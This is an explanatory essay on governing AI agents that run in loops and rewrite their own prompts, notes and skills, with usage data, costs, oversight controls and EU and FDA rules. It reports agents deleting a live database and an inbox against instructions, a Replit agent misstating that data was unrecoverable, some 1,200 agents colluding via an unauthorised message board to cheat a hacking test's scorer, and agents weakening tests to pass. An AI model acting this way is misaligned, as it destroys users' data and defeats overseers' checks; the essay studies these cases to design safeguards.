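Claude is allowed to edit the tests, and the easiest way to make a test pass is often to weaken it, so much depends on the reviewer catching such changes. Zarar's limits keep the cost down, but stopping after three clean runs may leave some of the flaky tests unrepaired. A test that fails on one run in ten will still pass three times in a row 73% of the time (0.9³), and ruling out a failure rate above 10% with 95% confidence would take 29 clean runs.

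### What has changed since AutoGPT

AutoGPT also prompted a model repeatedly, but people who used it in 2023 found it unreliable. It often repeated the same subtask, which developers blamed on its poor record of what it had already done. It also relied on its own feedback, so one error could lead to another. Will Knight of *Wired* asked it to find a public figure's email address, and it didn't find the right one. Another reviewer, Avram Piltch, complained that it never asked users to clarify what they wanted.

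Zarar's loop differs from it in several ways:

| | AutoGPT, 2023 | Flaky-test loop, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What chooses the next step | The model | An ordinary script |
| How it checks the work | The model's criticism of itself | Test results and a second model |
| When it stops | When the model declares the task complete or the user intervenes | After three clean runs, or 20 runs in total |
| Record of earlier attempts | A limited memory | Logs on disk and a counter |

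The models are also much more capable. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, that Claude Opus 4.5 had about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. That model dates from late 2025, and newer ones do better.

It is hard to say how much of the improvement comes from the models and how much from the checks and stop conditions, because they all changed together. The Reflexion experiments suggest that checks matter even when the model stays the same. The tasks also differ, since a program can verify a repaired test but not the result of a search for somebody's email address. A 2026 loop could still go wrong on a task like that search.

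Agents still get stuck repeating failed steps. *Agentic Coding in the Wild* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 13.5 million sessions with GitHub Copilot's coding agent from the first week of June 2026. About 9% of turns (a turn is everything an agent does between one user message and the next) fell into a pattern of repeated failures and retries. These turns had a median of 36 calls to the model, compared with 4.5 for all turns. Coding agents usually get an error message to work from, which AutoGPT often lacked, but they still need a stop condition for cases in which the message doesn't help.

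### How long agents run and how often people step in

*Run long horizon tasks with Codex* (Choi, 2026), a demonstration on OpenAI's site, describes one of the longest runs, in which an agent worked for about 25 hours without interruption and wrote some 30,000 lines of code for a design tool. Typical use looks very different. The table gives three sets of usage data, including one from Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy*, which analyses records from the customers of a software analytics company.

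| Source | Agent and period | Median turn | Long turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Code, October 2025 to January 2026 | About 45 seconds | By January, one in 1,000 lasted over 45 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research | Claude Code, spring 2026 | 1 minute | One in 1,000 lasted over 94 minutes |
| Liu and colleagues | GitHub Copilot, June 2026 | 63 seconds | One in ten lasted over 6.5 minutes |

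In Anthropic's data, the 99.9th percentile of turn length nearly doubled in three months, from under 25 minutes. Jellyfish Research reported 94 minutes, but it studied different users and counted idle time, so the figures aren't directly comparable. In a small sample of its longest runs, some agents were mainly waiting for a build to finish or repeating a scheduled check that produced nothing.

The developer Blahunka (2026) timed an overnight run for *My AI coding agents spend most of their time waiting*. A managing agent directed Claude Code agents as they built 11 features of a phone app, one after another. The run took 14.6 hours, but the model was working for only 26% of that time, or just under four hours. So a long run doesn't necessarily mean that the model has made a long series of decisions on its own.

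People also supervise agents differently as they gain experience. According to Anthropic, new users of Claude Code let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, and by their 750th session they did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. They seem to have moved from approving every action to watching and stepping in, although people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from the others from the start. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Unlike AutoGPT, Claude Code also stops to ask questions, and it does so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

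In a sample of nearly a million tool calls by Anthropic's business customers, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and 0.8% appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. At that rate, an agent would make nearly one irreversible call in every hundred, and many agent loops include hundreds of calls. Claude classified the calls, and Anthropic could not always tell whether a person checked the results later or whether an action was only a simulation.

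The biggest gap in the usage data is that it mostly leaves out loops. Anthropic's figures for turn length and interruptions cover only interactive sessions. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 such sessions, says that the non-interactive use it excludes is a substantial share of activity. Johnston and colleagues also left non-interactive tasks out of their running-time figures. A script such as Zarar's, which calls the model with nobody at the keyboard, may therefore not appear in any of these data.

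### How much of the text people write

In the interactive sessions that Anthropic studied, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Each prompt led to around ten actions by the agent on average, or about 16 when the model also made most of the planning decisions.

Most of the model's input in these sessions is a record of earlier work. In the Copilot data, the conversation history made up 48% of the input and messages from tool use made up 28%. The system prompt, which a company would normally approve, accounted for 14%. The history includes the user's messages as well as the agent's, but Liu and colleagues conclude that the input grows mainly because of the agent's own reasoning and actions.

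In Liu and colleagues' data, the harness condensed that history, a process called compaction, in 7.8% of all sessions and in 22.6% of those with long inputs. The median compaction removed 73% of the text. Sessions with at least one compaction used 44% of all tokens, so compaction affects a large share of the work. For privacy reasons, the researchers did not collect the text, so their data cannot be used to measure how often a summary dropped an instruction that still applied.

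According to Johnston and colleagues, the share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill (a stored procedure) rose from 5.4% on 1 March 2026 to 26.6% on 11 June. Many of these skills come from OpenAI or from other people in the user's organisation, and the figures don't show how many of them were written by agents.

People are also giving AI agents larger tasks. Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reports from the same research that 25.6% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours. The sample was one in 1,000 users, and a model estimated how long the tasks would take.

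### What the runs cost

An agent uses a lot of text because the harness resends the accumulated history to the model at each step. In the Copilot data, the median turn used about 228,000 input tokens and produced 1,900 output tokens. At GPT-4's lowest price in 2023, three cents per 1,000 input tokens, that input would have cost nearly $7, which helps explain why AutoGPT had a reputation for being expensive. Providers now charge less for recently processed text, which made up most of the input in these turns.

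Token use varies widely with how people work. About 9% of Copilot users ran long autonomous turns with a median of 1.1 million tokens each, roughly 50 times as many as for users who only asked questions. Liu and colleagues estimate that retries after failures multiply the computing work by up to four. This estimate seems to compare the 36 calls in a turn full of failures with the nine in an ordinary long turn. Compared with the median turn, the difference is eightfold.

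None of these figures show the cost of a finished job, which businesses need to know. A loop with a writer, a reviewer and up to five rounds may cost several times as much as a single attempt and still be cheaper than a mistake that reaches customers. Anthropic recommends trying a loop on a small part of the work first. Osmani warns that good practice depends heavily on how much a team can spend on tokens.

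### What happens to the output

There is less evidence on the quality of the work than on its quantity. *Agent-Generated Code Churns Faster* (Vaughan, 2026) describes a study of 110,000 pull requests to open-source projects, which compared code by five agents with code by people. Developers rewrote or deleted the agents' code sooner, and human-written lines survived at roughly double the rate. This is a reason for caution, but it does not prove that the agents' code was faulty. People may use agents more for experiments and early drafts, and may find it easier to replace code that took no effort to write. The study also covers coding agents in general, not loops in particular.

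Anthropic had a model read each session to judge whether it succeeded. When users had at least intermediate knowledge of the task, 28 to 33% of sessions ended in verified success, compared with 15% for novices. "Verified" required firm evidence, such as passing tests or the user's confirmation, so the remaining sessions weren't all failures. Over 90% of sessions with the more knowledgeable users succeeded at least partly. The gap between the two groups suggests that an agent's success still depends partly on who directs it, which is a concern for loops that run without human direction.

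Jellyfish Research reports that the longest turns produced about 20 times as many saved changes to the code as ordinary ones, and presents this as higher productivity. But those turns lasted at least 94 minutes, while the median turn lasted one minute, so they probably produced fewer changes per minute. It also found that in 83% of the longest turns, people were involved for less than a third of the time. This partly follows from how a turn is defined, since it ends when a person steps in.

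Developers who use loops every day tend to be careful about what they delegate. In *Practical Loop Engineering*, Osmani (2026) describes running five to ten agents at once but fully delegating only tasks with clear limits and a clear stopping point. In his June essay, he warned that "a loop running unattended is also a loop making mistakes unattended".

### When an agent acts against an instruction

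The best-known incident happened in July 2025, while Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes software for users. According to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database* (2025), Lemkin said that the agent deleted the live database despite an instruction not to change any code without permission. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly stated that the data could not be restored, and that Lemkin later recovered it by hand.

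Self-written instructions seem to have been present in this case, as they are whenever an agent plans its own steps, but there is no good evidence that they were the cause. The published accounts say that the agent acted against an instruction. They don't describe it replacing the instruction with a saved note or leaving it out of a summary. Tom's Hardware reports that when Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent said it had "panicked instead of thinking". A model can generate a plausible explanation after the event whether or not it is true, and this agent had just been wrong about the backup.

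The mistake did so much damage because the ban on changes was only text in a conversation, and the agent still had access to the live database. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, responded by separating the test database from the live one and adding a mode in which the agent can only plan. Separate databases would have protected Lemkin's data whatever the reason for the deletion.

Incidents like this can't show how often agents fail. Lemkin wrote about the deletion because it was a disaster, and few people would write about an agent that obeyed the same instruction. The number of uneventful runs is unknown but must be very large. If one session in a million destroyed something important, the Copilot sample alone would contain 13 or 14 such cases in one week, and most would never reach the press. These incidents also can't show whether self-written instructions raise the risk, since human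 developers delete live databases by mistake too. To find out, researchers would have to compare similar jobs with and without such instructions.

Self-written text had a larger role in an incident at OpenAI in July 2026, when agents taking a hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report for METR that the agents coordinated over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents, all running in separate environments, used the board. Within four hours they had found a general way to cheat on the test, and then they worked together to get the scoring system to accept the results.

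The messages contained instructions and findings that agents wrote for other agents. Without them, so many agents could hardly have worked together for days. The messages were therefore part of the cause, but they don't explain why the agents set out to cheat. The setting was unusual, because a business would rarely run over a thousand agents on a hacking test. Still, checking each agent's approved prompt would not have revealed what the agents were telling one another to do.

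## How a business can control instructions that change

When a firm approves a prompt, someone has read that particular text and checked its test results. The approval is meaningful only while the system uses that text. A system that writes its own prompts may be using a different text a week later, without anyone having decided to change it.

A prompt optimised before release is the easiest to control. A firm can approve it much as it would a software update, and needs to review it again only when the prompt, the tools or the model change. If the system adds notes during use, the approval is out of date after the first new note, so the firm has to approve the changes or limit what any note can affect. Instructions written during a run don't exist when the firm gives its approval, and the run may end before anyone can read them. The firm can decide in advance only what the agent can do, when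 it has to stop and what record it leaves.

An agent can also lose part of an approved text. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest emails to delete, but told it "don't action until I tell you to". According to Fortune (2026), the agent deleted the whole inbox, although the same set-up had worked for weeks on a test inbox. In a post quoted by the developer Simon Willison, Yue wrote that the real inbox was big enough to trigger compaction, during which the agent "lost my original instruction". This is Yue's own diagnosis, but experiments make it plausible.

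The table lists the main controls.

| Control | Failure it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Versioned text with readable differences | Nobody knows what changed, or when | Somebody has to read the differences |
| Paired comparison before release | A change fixes one problem and causes another | Test runs, and a delay for good changes |
| A grader the system cannot edit | The system passes by changing the test | Separate staff and access rights |
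| Protected instructions | A rewrite or summary drops a rule | A little space in every prompt, and upkeep |
| Itemised notes with rollback | A bad lesson stays, or takes good ones with it when it goes | Records of where each note came from |
| Permissions enforced outside the prompt | The agent breaks a rule it can see | Set-up for every new tool |
| Spending limits and stop conditions | A loop repeats a mistake or never ends | Some jobs stop unfinished |
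| Logs that tie each action to the text in force | Nobody can find the instruction behind an error | Storage, and customers' data in the logs |

### Keeping rules from disappearing

In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents long tasks with three rules against cheating, such as staying off the internet. On average, the first summary of an agent's work left out about one of the three rules, and the tenth left out about two. In records of real programming sessions, summaries dropped instructions about how to work or what to leave alone around six times as often as descriptions of what to build. But summarizing earlier, and therefore more often, made no measurable difference to the task scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so a firm that monitors only task success could lose its rules without noticing.

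Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, tested whether agents still follow a rule once it is gone from their context. Seven models worked under rules such as a ban on purchases above $100, and later received a request that would break the rule. When the rule was still in their context, they broke it in none of 189 trials. After the context had been compacted into a summary once, they broke it in 30% of trials, almost always when the summary had omitted the rule. Violations rose far more for company-specific rules than for rules the models tend to follow anyway, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The summaries were deliberately short, which probably exaggerates the effect. When Chen varied the length, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones.

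Violations didn't rise when the rule was in the system message, which the harness left intact. Putting the rule back after each compaction also brought violations down to zero, and took only about 47 tokens. The harness should also stop the agent or a prompt optimiser from editing the protected passage. Somebody still has to decide which rules belong there and remove them when the policy changes. No violations in 189 trials is compatible with a true rate of up to 1.6%, so I wouldn't want a protected instruction to be the only safeguard for large sums of money.

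### Testing a change before it takes effect

A single line can do harm that tests miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line in the system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 words in its final answer. Several weeks of internal tests found no problem, and the company released the line on 16 April 2026. While investigating users' complaints, engineers ran a wider set of tests, removing individual lines to see the effect of each, and one test showed a 3% drop with this line in place. They removed it on 20 April. Anthropic now runs a broad set of tests on every change to the prompt. If a change might make the model less capable, the company also adds a waiting period and releases the change gradually.

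A business also needs to test the rules an AI system writes for itself before adopting them. *Self-Healing Harness for Runtime Oversight of Agent Self-Modification* (Tayebati, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which agents wrote rules after failing tasks, including simulated airline and retail service. A program outside the agents' control then replayed up to three past failures and two past successes with the new rule in place. It kept the rule only if at least one failure improved and no replayed case's score fell by 0.05 or more. About a quarter of all the rules tested by replay fixed the problem they were written for but made something else worse. These made up 211 of the 383 rules that failed the test. Some of the apparent damage may be random variation, because the researchers didn't check whether a second replay would give the same result.

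The agents could not edit the grader, the stored cases or the record of decisions, so they couldn't pass by weakening the test. The whole arrangement cost 72% more than running the agents without it and took 1.7 to 7 times as long. In one series of tasks, the agent still fell from 1.7 points ahead of its unmodified twin to 1.6 points behind as its active rules grew from 13 to 70, although the gate had approved each rule individually. A firm therefore has to test the full set of rules as well as the new ones. Tayebati and colleagues didn't run a version that accepted every rule, so how much the gate itself helped is unknown.

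A protected grader can still have the wrong pass mark. *Self-Evolving Agents* (Kwatra, Maguranis and colleagues, 2025), a guide on OpenAI's developer site, uses four graders to check summaries of a drug application. Its simplified sample code accepts a summary that passes three of the four. A summary could therefore leave out every chemical name and still be accepted, so some checks have to be compulsory, whatever the average score.

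The system's own mistakes are the best source of new tests. OpenAI's *Build an Agent Improvement Loop with Traces, Evals, and Codex* (2026) shows how to turn people's comments on real runs into tests that a firm can rerun before each later change.

### Versions, rollback and logs

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends keeping skill files under version control, the system programmers use to track code, so that every change is recorded with its time and author, human or agent. A reviewer can then read only the lines that changed. This kind of review works well for itemised notes such as ACE's entries, but it is nearly useless if the model rewrites the whole file each time, because every line shows up as new.

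Kwatra and colleagues store each prompt with its model, a timestamp and, where available, the IDs of its tests. But their sample rollback function deletes all later versions. If a firm goes back from version 5 to version 3, it loses its record of the faulty prompt, and the next prompt is also numbered version 4. A log that must satisfy an audit should keep versions 4 and 5 and add an entry for the return to version 3.

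The system in *EvoAgent* (2026) rejects an agent's proposed change to a skill if somebody has edited the skill since the proposal, so an old suggestion can't overwrite a newer correction. It keeps one previous version of each skill, which is enough to undo the latest change but not a mistake discovered after further changes.

Rolling back notes is harder than rolling back a prompt, because a skill file may already repeat a bad lesson from them, as in the refund example. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes a log that shows which agent and session each note came from, and lets developers restore earlier versions. They can also make a shared store read-only, which suits notes on company policy. *ChronoMem* (2026) proposes restoring the agent's entire memory to an earlier state instead of reverting single entries. That would remove the bad lesson and the skill file,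 but also every good lesson learned since. A firm that records which notes each skill draws on can remove only that lesson and that file. It should also restart any open sessions, as it would after a change of goal.

To trace an error, a business needs a log that records, for each action, the prompt version, the notes and skills the agent had loaded, any summary that replaced the history, and the model that answered. Recording the model matters because a supplier can reroute requests without notice, as the re-tests on strong models showed. Yang and Li compared the model named in every response with the one they had asked for, and this check later caught three more reroutings. *The Log is the Agent* (2026) also proposes logging each self-modification as an event, so that developers could copy a run at the point of change and compare how it continues with and without the new rule. That would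 be very useful, but it is still a design with no measured results.

### Limits that don't depend on the prompt

A rule in the prompt only makes a violation less likely. But if the payment system rejects refunds above $50 without a supervisor's code, nothing the AI writes in its own instructions can change that. Such controls take work to maintain. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability.

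A skill can give an agent tools as well as instructions. In EvoAgent, a skill can name plugins that the system connects when it loads the skill, so a business that approves the text also approves the tools. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests restricting agents to skills whose tools they already have permission to use.

Limits on spending and repetition also belong in code, as in Zarar's loop, where a script counts the runs. What the system does when it reaches a limit matters as much as the limit itself. Kwatra and colleagues advise alerting an engineer when the retries run out. But their sample code rewrites the prompt after the last failed attempt and uses the untested prompt on the next document. Returning to the last approved version is a safer default.

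### A week at a customer-service desk

Suppose an online shop has an assistant that answers 1,000 emails a day, can issue refunds and proposes 20 new notes a week. The notes stay in a queue and don't affect replies until the shop releases them. The statistics in this example apply to any similar system.

If the assistant failed on 1% of emails, it would pass 300 tests in a row only 4.9% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰). So if no failure appears in 300 representative tests, the failure rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence. Testing 20 notes separately would take 6,000 tests a week, almost as many as the 7,000 real emails, while testing and releasing them as one weekly batch takes 300.

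If the batch fails, staff can find the faulty note by repeatedly splitting the batch in half and testing each part, which usually takes far fewer than 6,000 tests. A useful correction may have to wait a week for the next batch, so a supervisor should be able to write an urgent one by hand. Batching is only safe if new notes stay inactive until they have been tested. If they took effect immediately, weekly testing would leave the shop exposed to the kind of sudden collapse seen in the refund experiment.

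The 300-test standard often rejects assistants that meet the target. An assistant with a true failure rate of 0.5%, well within the target, would still fail at least one of the 300 tests 78% of the time. Allowing one failure raises the number of tests to about 470. If the grader misses one failure in five, the shop needs 375 tests with no recorded failures to support the same conclusion. The tests also have to resemble the real work in both length and content. Yue's small test inbox never triggered compaction, so no number of trials on it would have revealed the problem.

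Before the tests, a supervisor reads the 20 notes. One recommends offering a refund whenever a parcel is late, because customers give conversations with refunds high ratings. The supervisor deletes it. But suppose the supervisor misses a subtler version, and refunds that nobody asked for rise from 1% of conversations to 2%.

To detect that rise from 1% to 2%, the shop needs to audit about 800 conversations, using a one-sided 5% test with 80% power (an 80% chance of noticing a real doubling). It would expect eight unrequested refunds if nothing had changed and 16 if the rate had doubled. An alarm set at 13 refunds roughly meets both the 5% and 80% targets. This assumes the shop already knows its normal rate is 1%. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier sample, it needs about 1,800 conversations from before the change and 1,800 from after it.

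Reading 800 conversations at two minutes each would take 27 hours. But the payment system lists every refund, so the auditor can skip conversations without one. If 6% of conversations end in a refund, the auditor has 48 to read, which takes about an hour and a half. When the alarm goes off, the shop can use the log to find which notes were in force for the extra refunds and remove the one responsible. At $30 a refund, the mistake costs about $300 a day until the note is removed. A daily cap in the payment system limits the loss if refunds rise much more steeply.

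### What human and model reviewers miss

Review takes away some of the speed that justified automation. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code works nine times longer between interruptions when a model checks its commands than under the previous default of asking the user. This is a strong objection to having a person approve every action, but a much weaker one to having a person read 20 notes a week, which takes minutes. The delay to good changes is still a real drawback.

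People also approve requests by habit. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone is weak evidence of habit. The company therefore had 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands overall, with the rate falling from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. The model reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

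The published counts also show how much the two kinds of reviewer would achieve together:

| | Tester refused | Tester approved |
|---|---|---|
| Model blocked the command | 137 | 800 |
| Model allowed the command | 6 | 110 |

Using the person as well as the model would have raised the share of commands caught from 89.0% to 89.6%, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands that the model missed. At their overall rate, they would have caught about 16. So people and models seem to miss some of the same commands.

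Anthropic sells the product and ran the study, and the testers weren't risking their own systems. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test of an earlier version, used deliberately ambiguous cases and found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because the reviewer didn't check file edits. Those unchecked edits matter here because agents often save notes and skills by editing files.

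Users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code showed them, compared with 3% of requests for single actions. The difference suggests that people consider a few substantial decisions more carefully than many small ones, which is another reason to review changes in batches, although plans may also be wrong more often.

A second model is not an independent check either. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when they came from different companies. Newer models show the same pattern. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) examined the wrong verdicts in which a specialised classifier called Jev was most confident.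 On those cases, 96% of the verdicts from three language models repeated Jev's mistake, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. Some of these apparent mistakes may be errors in the human labels, which would inflate the agreement.

The same three models were right on 70 to 80% of yes-or-no criteria, such as whether a chemistry answer included a required point. That is far too inaccurate for the shop's 300 tests, because a grader that wrongly failed even one good reply in ten would raise about 30 false alarms when there were only three real failures to find. Where possible, the shop should use a program to check facts, such as whether the order qualified for a refund, and have people settle the cases that a model flags. In Rao and Callison-Burch's tests, passing uncertain cases from one model to another improved on the best single judge by only 2.7 points at most, even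 when they chose the cut-off with hindsight.

### Matching oversight to the harm

Since careful review is scarce, it should go where an error would do the most harm and be hardest to reverse. Anthropic graded sessions on a similar scale in its study of auto mode, from 0 for a reversible change to a scratch file, through 7 for deleting rows from a live database, to 10 for irreversible harm to a whole company. For a business, four levels are probably enough:

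| An error would be | Example | Changes to instructions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor and easy to undo | Filing an email in the wrong folder | Take effect at once; staff check a sample | No approval |
| Minor but hard to undo | A small refund, or a wrong delivery date | Wait for the weekly batch and its tests | Limits in code, with regular audits |
| Serious but easy to undo | Changing prices across the shop | Also need a named person's approval and a gradual release | A cap on the size of any change, and a saved earlier state |
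| Serious and hard to undo | Deleting customer records | Only people write them | A person approves each one, or the agent has no access |

A bad instruction causes the same error repeatedly, so the harm to consider is the total across all those errors. One mistaken $30 refund is trivial, but ten a day come to $9,000 in a month. A change counts as easy to undo only if somebody is likely to notice it in time.

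The bottom row of the table relies on human approval, which looks weak given the results above. Approvals at this level have to be rare enough for each to get careful attention. Making the action reversible is often better. If deleted records stay recoverable for 30 days, or large refunds wait an hour before payment, an error belongs in a higher row and the firm depends less on someone catching it at approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

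### Who owns the goal, the grader and the release

*Self-improving agents*, by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools, argues that proposing a change, testing it and putting it into use should be separate jobs. The system that proposes a change shouldn't be able to redefine the test, and it doesn't need the authority to release a fix in order to find a fault. It also makes sense to divide these jobs among staff in the same way.

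The head of customer service should be responsible for the goal, because that person answers for complaints and the cost of refunds. If a team judged only on customer ratings set the goal, the refund problem would be there from the start. A team whose own results don't depend on the score, such as quality or audit, should be responsible for the grader and keep the held-out tests away from the developers and the optimiser.

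One named manager should decide whether to release a new version, after reviewing the differences, the paired results and the list of known failures. The same applies when the supplier changes the model. Rolling back should be easier than releasing, so any engineer on duty should be able to restore the last approved version without asking first, and explain it afterwards. A small firm may not have enough people to fill every role separately, but the person who builds the system should at least not be the one who decides whether it passed.

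## What laws and official guidance require when a system changes itself

The European Union's AI Act has the most detailed rules on when a change needs a new legal assessment and who is responsible for it if something goes wrong. A manager's approval doesn't settle either question. For a limited set of high-risk uses, the need for a new assessment depends mainly on whether the company behind the system planned for the change and what effect it has. Most other uses need no official approval.

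If an AI system rewrites its own prompt, its provider or deployer has to answer for the result, not the software. Springlex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain* defines the provider under the Act as the person or organisation that develops the system. The deployer is whoever uses the system in the course of their work.

### Which uses the EU rules cover, and from when

The European Commission's *AI Act* overview gives examples of high-risk uses, including software that sorts CVs, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, exam scoring, and safety components in transport or robot-assisted surgery. The examples do not include sorting customers' emails or issuing ordinary shop refunds.

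A provider may decide that a listed system isn't high-risk, for instance because it only does a preparatory task, but an authority can overrule that decision. Under the Act, a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk, and that includes nearly every tool that ranks job applicants.

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. As of December 2026, a system that screens job applicants doesn't have to meet them yet, but data protection and discrimination law already apply to it.

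Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs". However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such changes. A recital of the original Act treats a significant change as equivalent in substance to a "substantial modification", the term the Act uses for newer systems. But the test for a substantial modification compares the change with the system's first conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the high-risk requirements. An older system may never have had one, so it is unclear what a firm should compare its new prompt with.

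### What counts as a substantial modification

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels research centre, sets out the definition in Article 3(23). A change is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions:

1. The provider did not foresee or plan it in the initial conformity assessment.
2. It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or it alters the purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

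A system that has undergone such a change needs a new conformity assessment, even if the same firm keeps using it. Calling this "approval" is slightly misleading, because among the listed uses only biometric systems can require an outside assessor. The provider of a recruitment screener, for example, carries out its own assessment and keeps the documents in case a regulator wants to see them.

There is also an exception for systems that continue to learn. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, it covers changes that were "pre-determined by the provider at the moment of the initial conformity assessment" and that the provider recorded in the technical documentation.

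Whether rewriting a prompt counts as learning is debatable, since the model's weights stay the same. The European Commission's *Recital 128* page explains "learn" as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", which describes a prompt optimiser or a set of self-written notes quite well. But the drafters were probably thinking of retraining, and a recital only guides interpretation. The question may matter less than it seems, because the general definition already excludes any change the provider foresaw or planned.

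### Is a prompt edit configuration or modification?

On one reading, editing a prompt is ordinary configuration. EU product guidance generally treats software updates as maintenance if they don't affect compliance, and a vendor may offer a prompt box as one setting among many. If each edit required a new assessment, firms would put off correcting even obvious mistakes. CERRE argues for keeping routine updates outside the regime for much the same reason. (Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com are among the members that supported the series, and a narrow reading would suit them, but the paper presents its views as the author's own.)

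The other reading is that the prompt is part of the system, so changing it modifies the system. CERRE's list of changes that can alter a system's risks includes "revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities". In one of its examples, a personnel department uses the vendor's interface to adjust the weights for ranking candidates and lower the cut-off for the shortlist. This may change the risks even though the code and training data stay the same.

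The second reading fits the definition better, because the definition covers any change to the system and depends on the change's effects. It also fits the experiments, such as the one in which a coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after saving its own strategies. But this reading doesn't make every edit substantial. Correcting a spelling mistake also modifies the system, but almost certainly doesn't affect its compliance.

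The law sets no threshold between those extremes. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. CERRE suggests numerical limits where feasible, lists of examples on each side of the line, and perhaps a periodic check on whether many small updates have added up to a substantial modification. Until official guidance settles the matter, a provider's safest evidence is a plan written before the first assessment and test results showing that each new prompt stayed within it.

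### Duties that continue between assessments

A provider may not need a new assessment for a planned change, but the system must still meet the high-risk requirements at all times. Article 15 requires providers of systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which a system's biased output influences its later input.

Suppose a screener gives low scores to people with gaps in their careers. Recruiters then hire mostly from its shortlist, and the next month the optimiser uses those hires as the correct answers. The new prompt gives people with career gaps even lower scores, and the screener's agreement with the recruiters goes up. Recruiters could break this loop by grading a random sample of all applications without seeing the system's scores.

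Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, watch for their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output and stop it. Monthly rewriting makes its limits harder to understand, since someone who learned in January how the screener fails may be looking for the wrong mistakes by June. The Act doesn't require employers to retrain overseers after each new prompt, but overseers can hardly understand the system's limits if they don't know what has changed.

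Under Article 26, deployers must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign oversight to competent people with the authority to act, and monitor the system. If they have reason to think the system presents a risk, they must inform the provider and suspend its use. They must also keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. For a system that changes monthly, these logs are of limited use unless they record which prompt was behind each decision.

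### Advance approval for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed system for planned changes. A medical device manufacturer normally needs a new review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without another submission, provided it follows the plan.

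The FDA's final December 2024 guidance for devices with AI recommends three parts. The table's last column applies each part to self-written text, though the FDA did not design them for that.

| Part of the plan | What the maker provides | With a self-written prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | A limited number of specific changes that it can test | The provider can name the passages that may change and why, but not the future wording |
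| Modification protocol | The data, retraining method, tests, pass marks and release procedure | Works well if the optimiser can't alter the tests or the grader |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, and of the changes together | Difficult, because one sentence can affect cases that seem unrelated to it |

Under such a plan, the FDA authorises a kind of change, a way of making it and the tests it has to pass, and a firm could specify all of these for a prompt. The firm wouldn't have to list every sentence an optimiser might write, just as a device maker that retrains a model doesn't have to list the future weights.

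The main difficulty is that a prompt can change what a system does as well as how well it does it. Software that labels heart rhythms normally does the same job after retraining, perhaps more accurately, but a new sentence in an agent's instructions could lead it to contact patients or use another tool. A change plan therefore suits a system whose output has a narrow, fixed form, such as a score from 1 to 5 on each of six criteria. It is much less suitable for an agent with open-ended notes and many tools, unless limits outside the prompt already prevent the agent from taking on new kinds of work.

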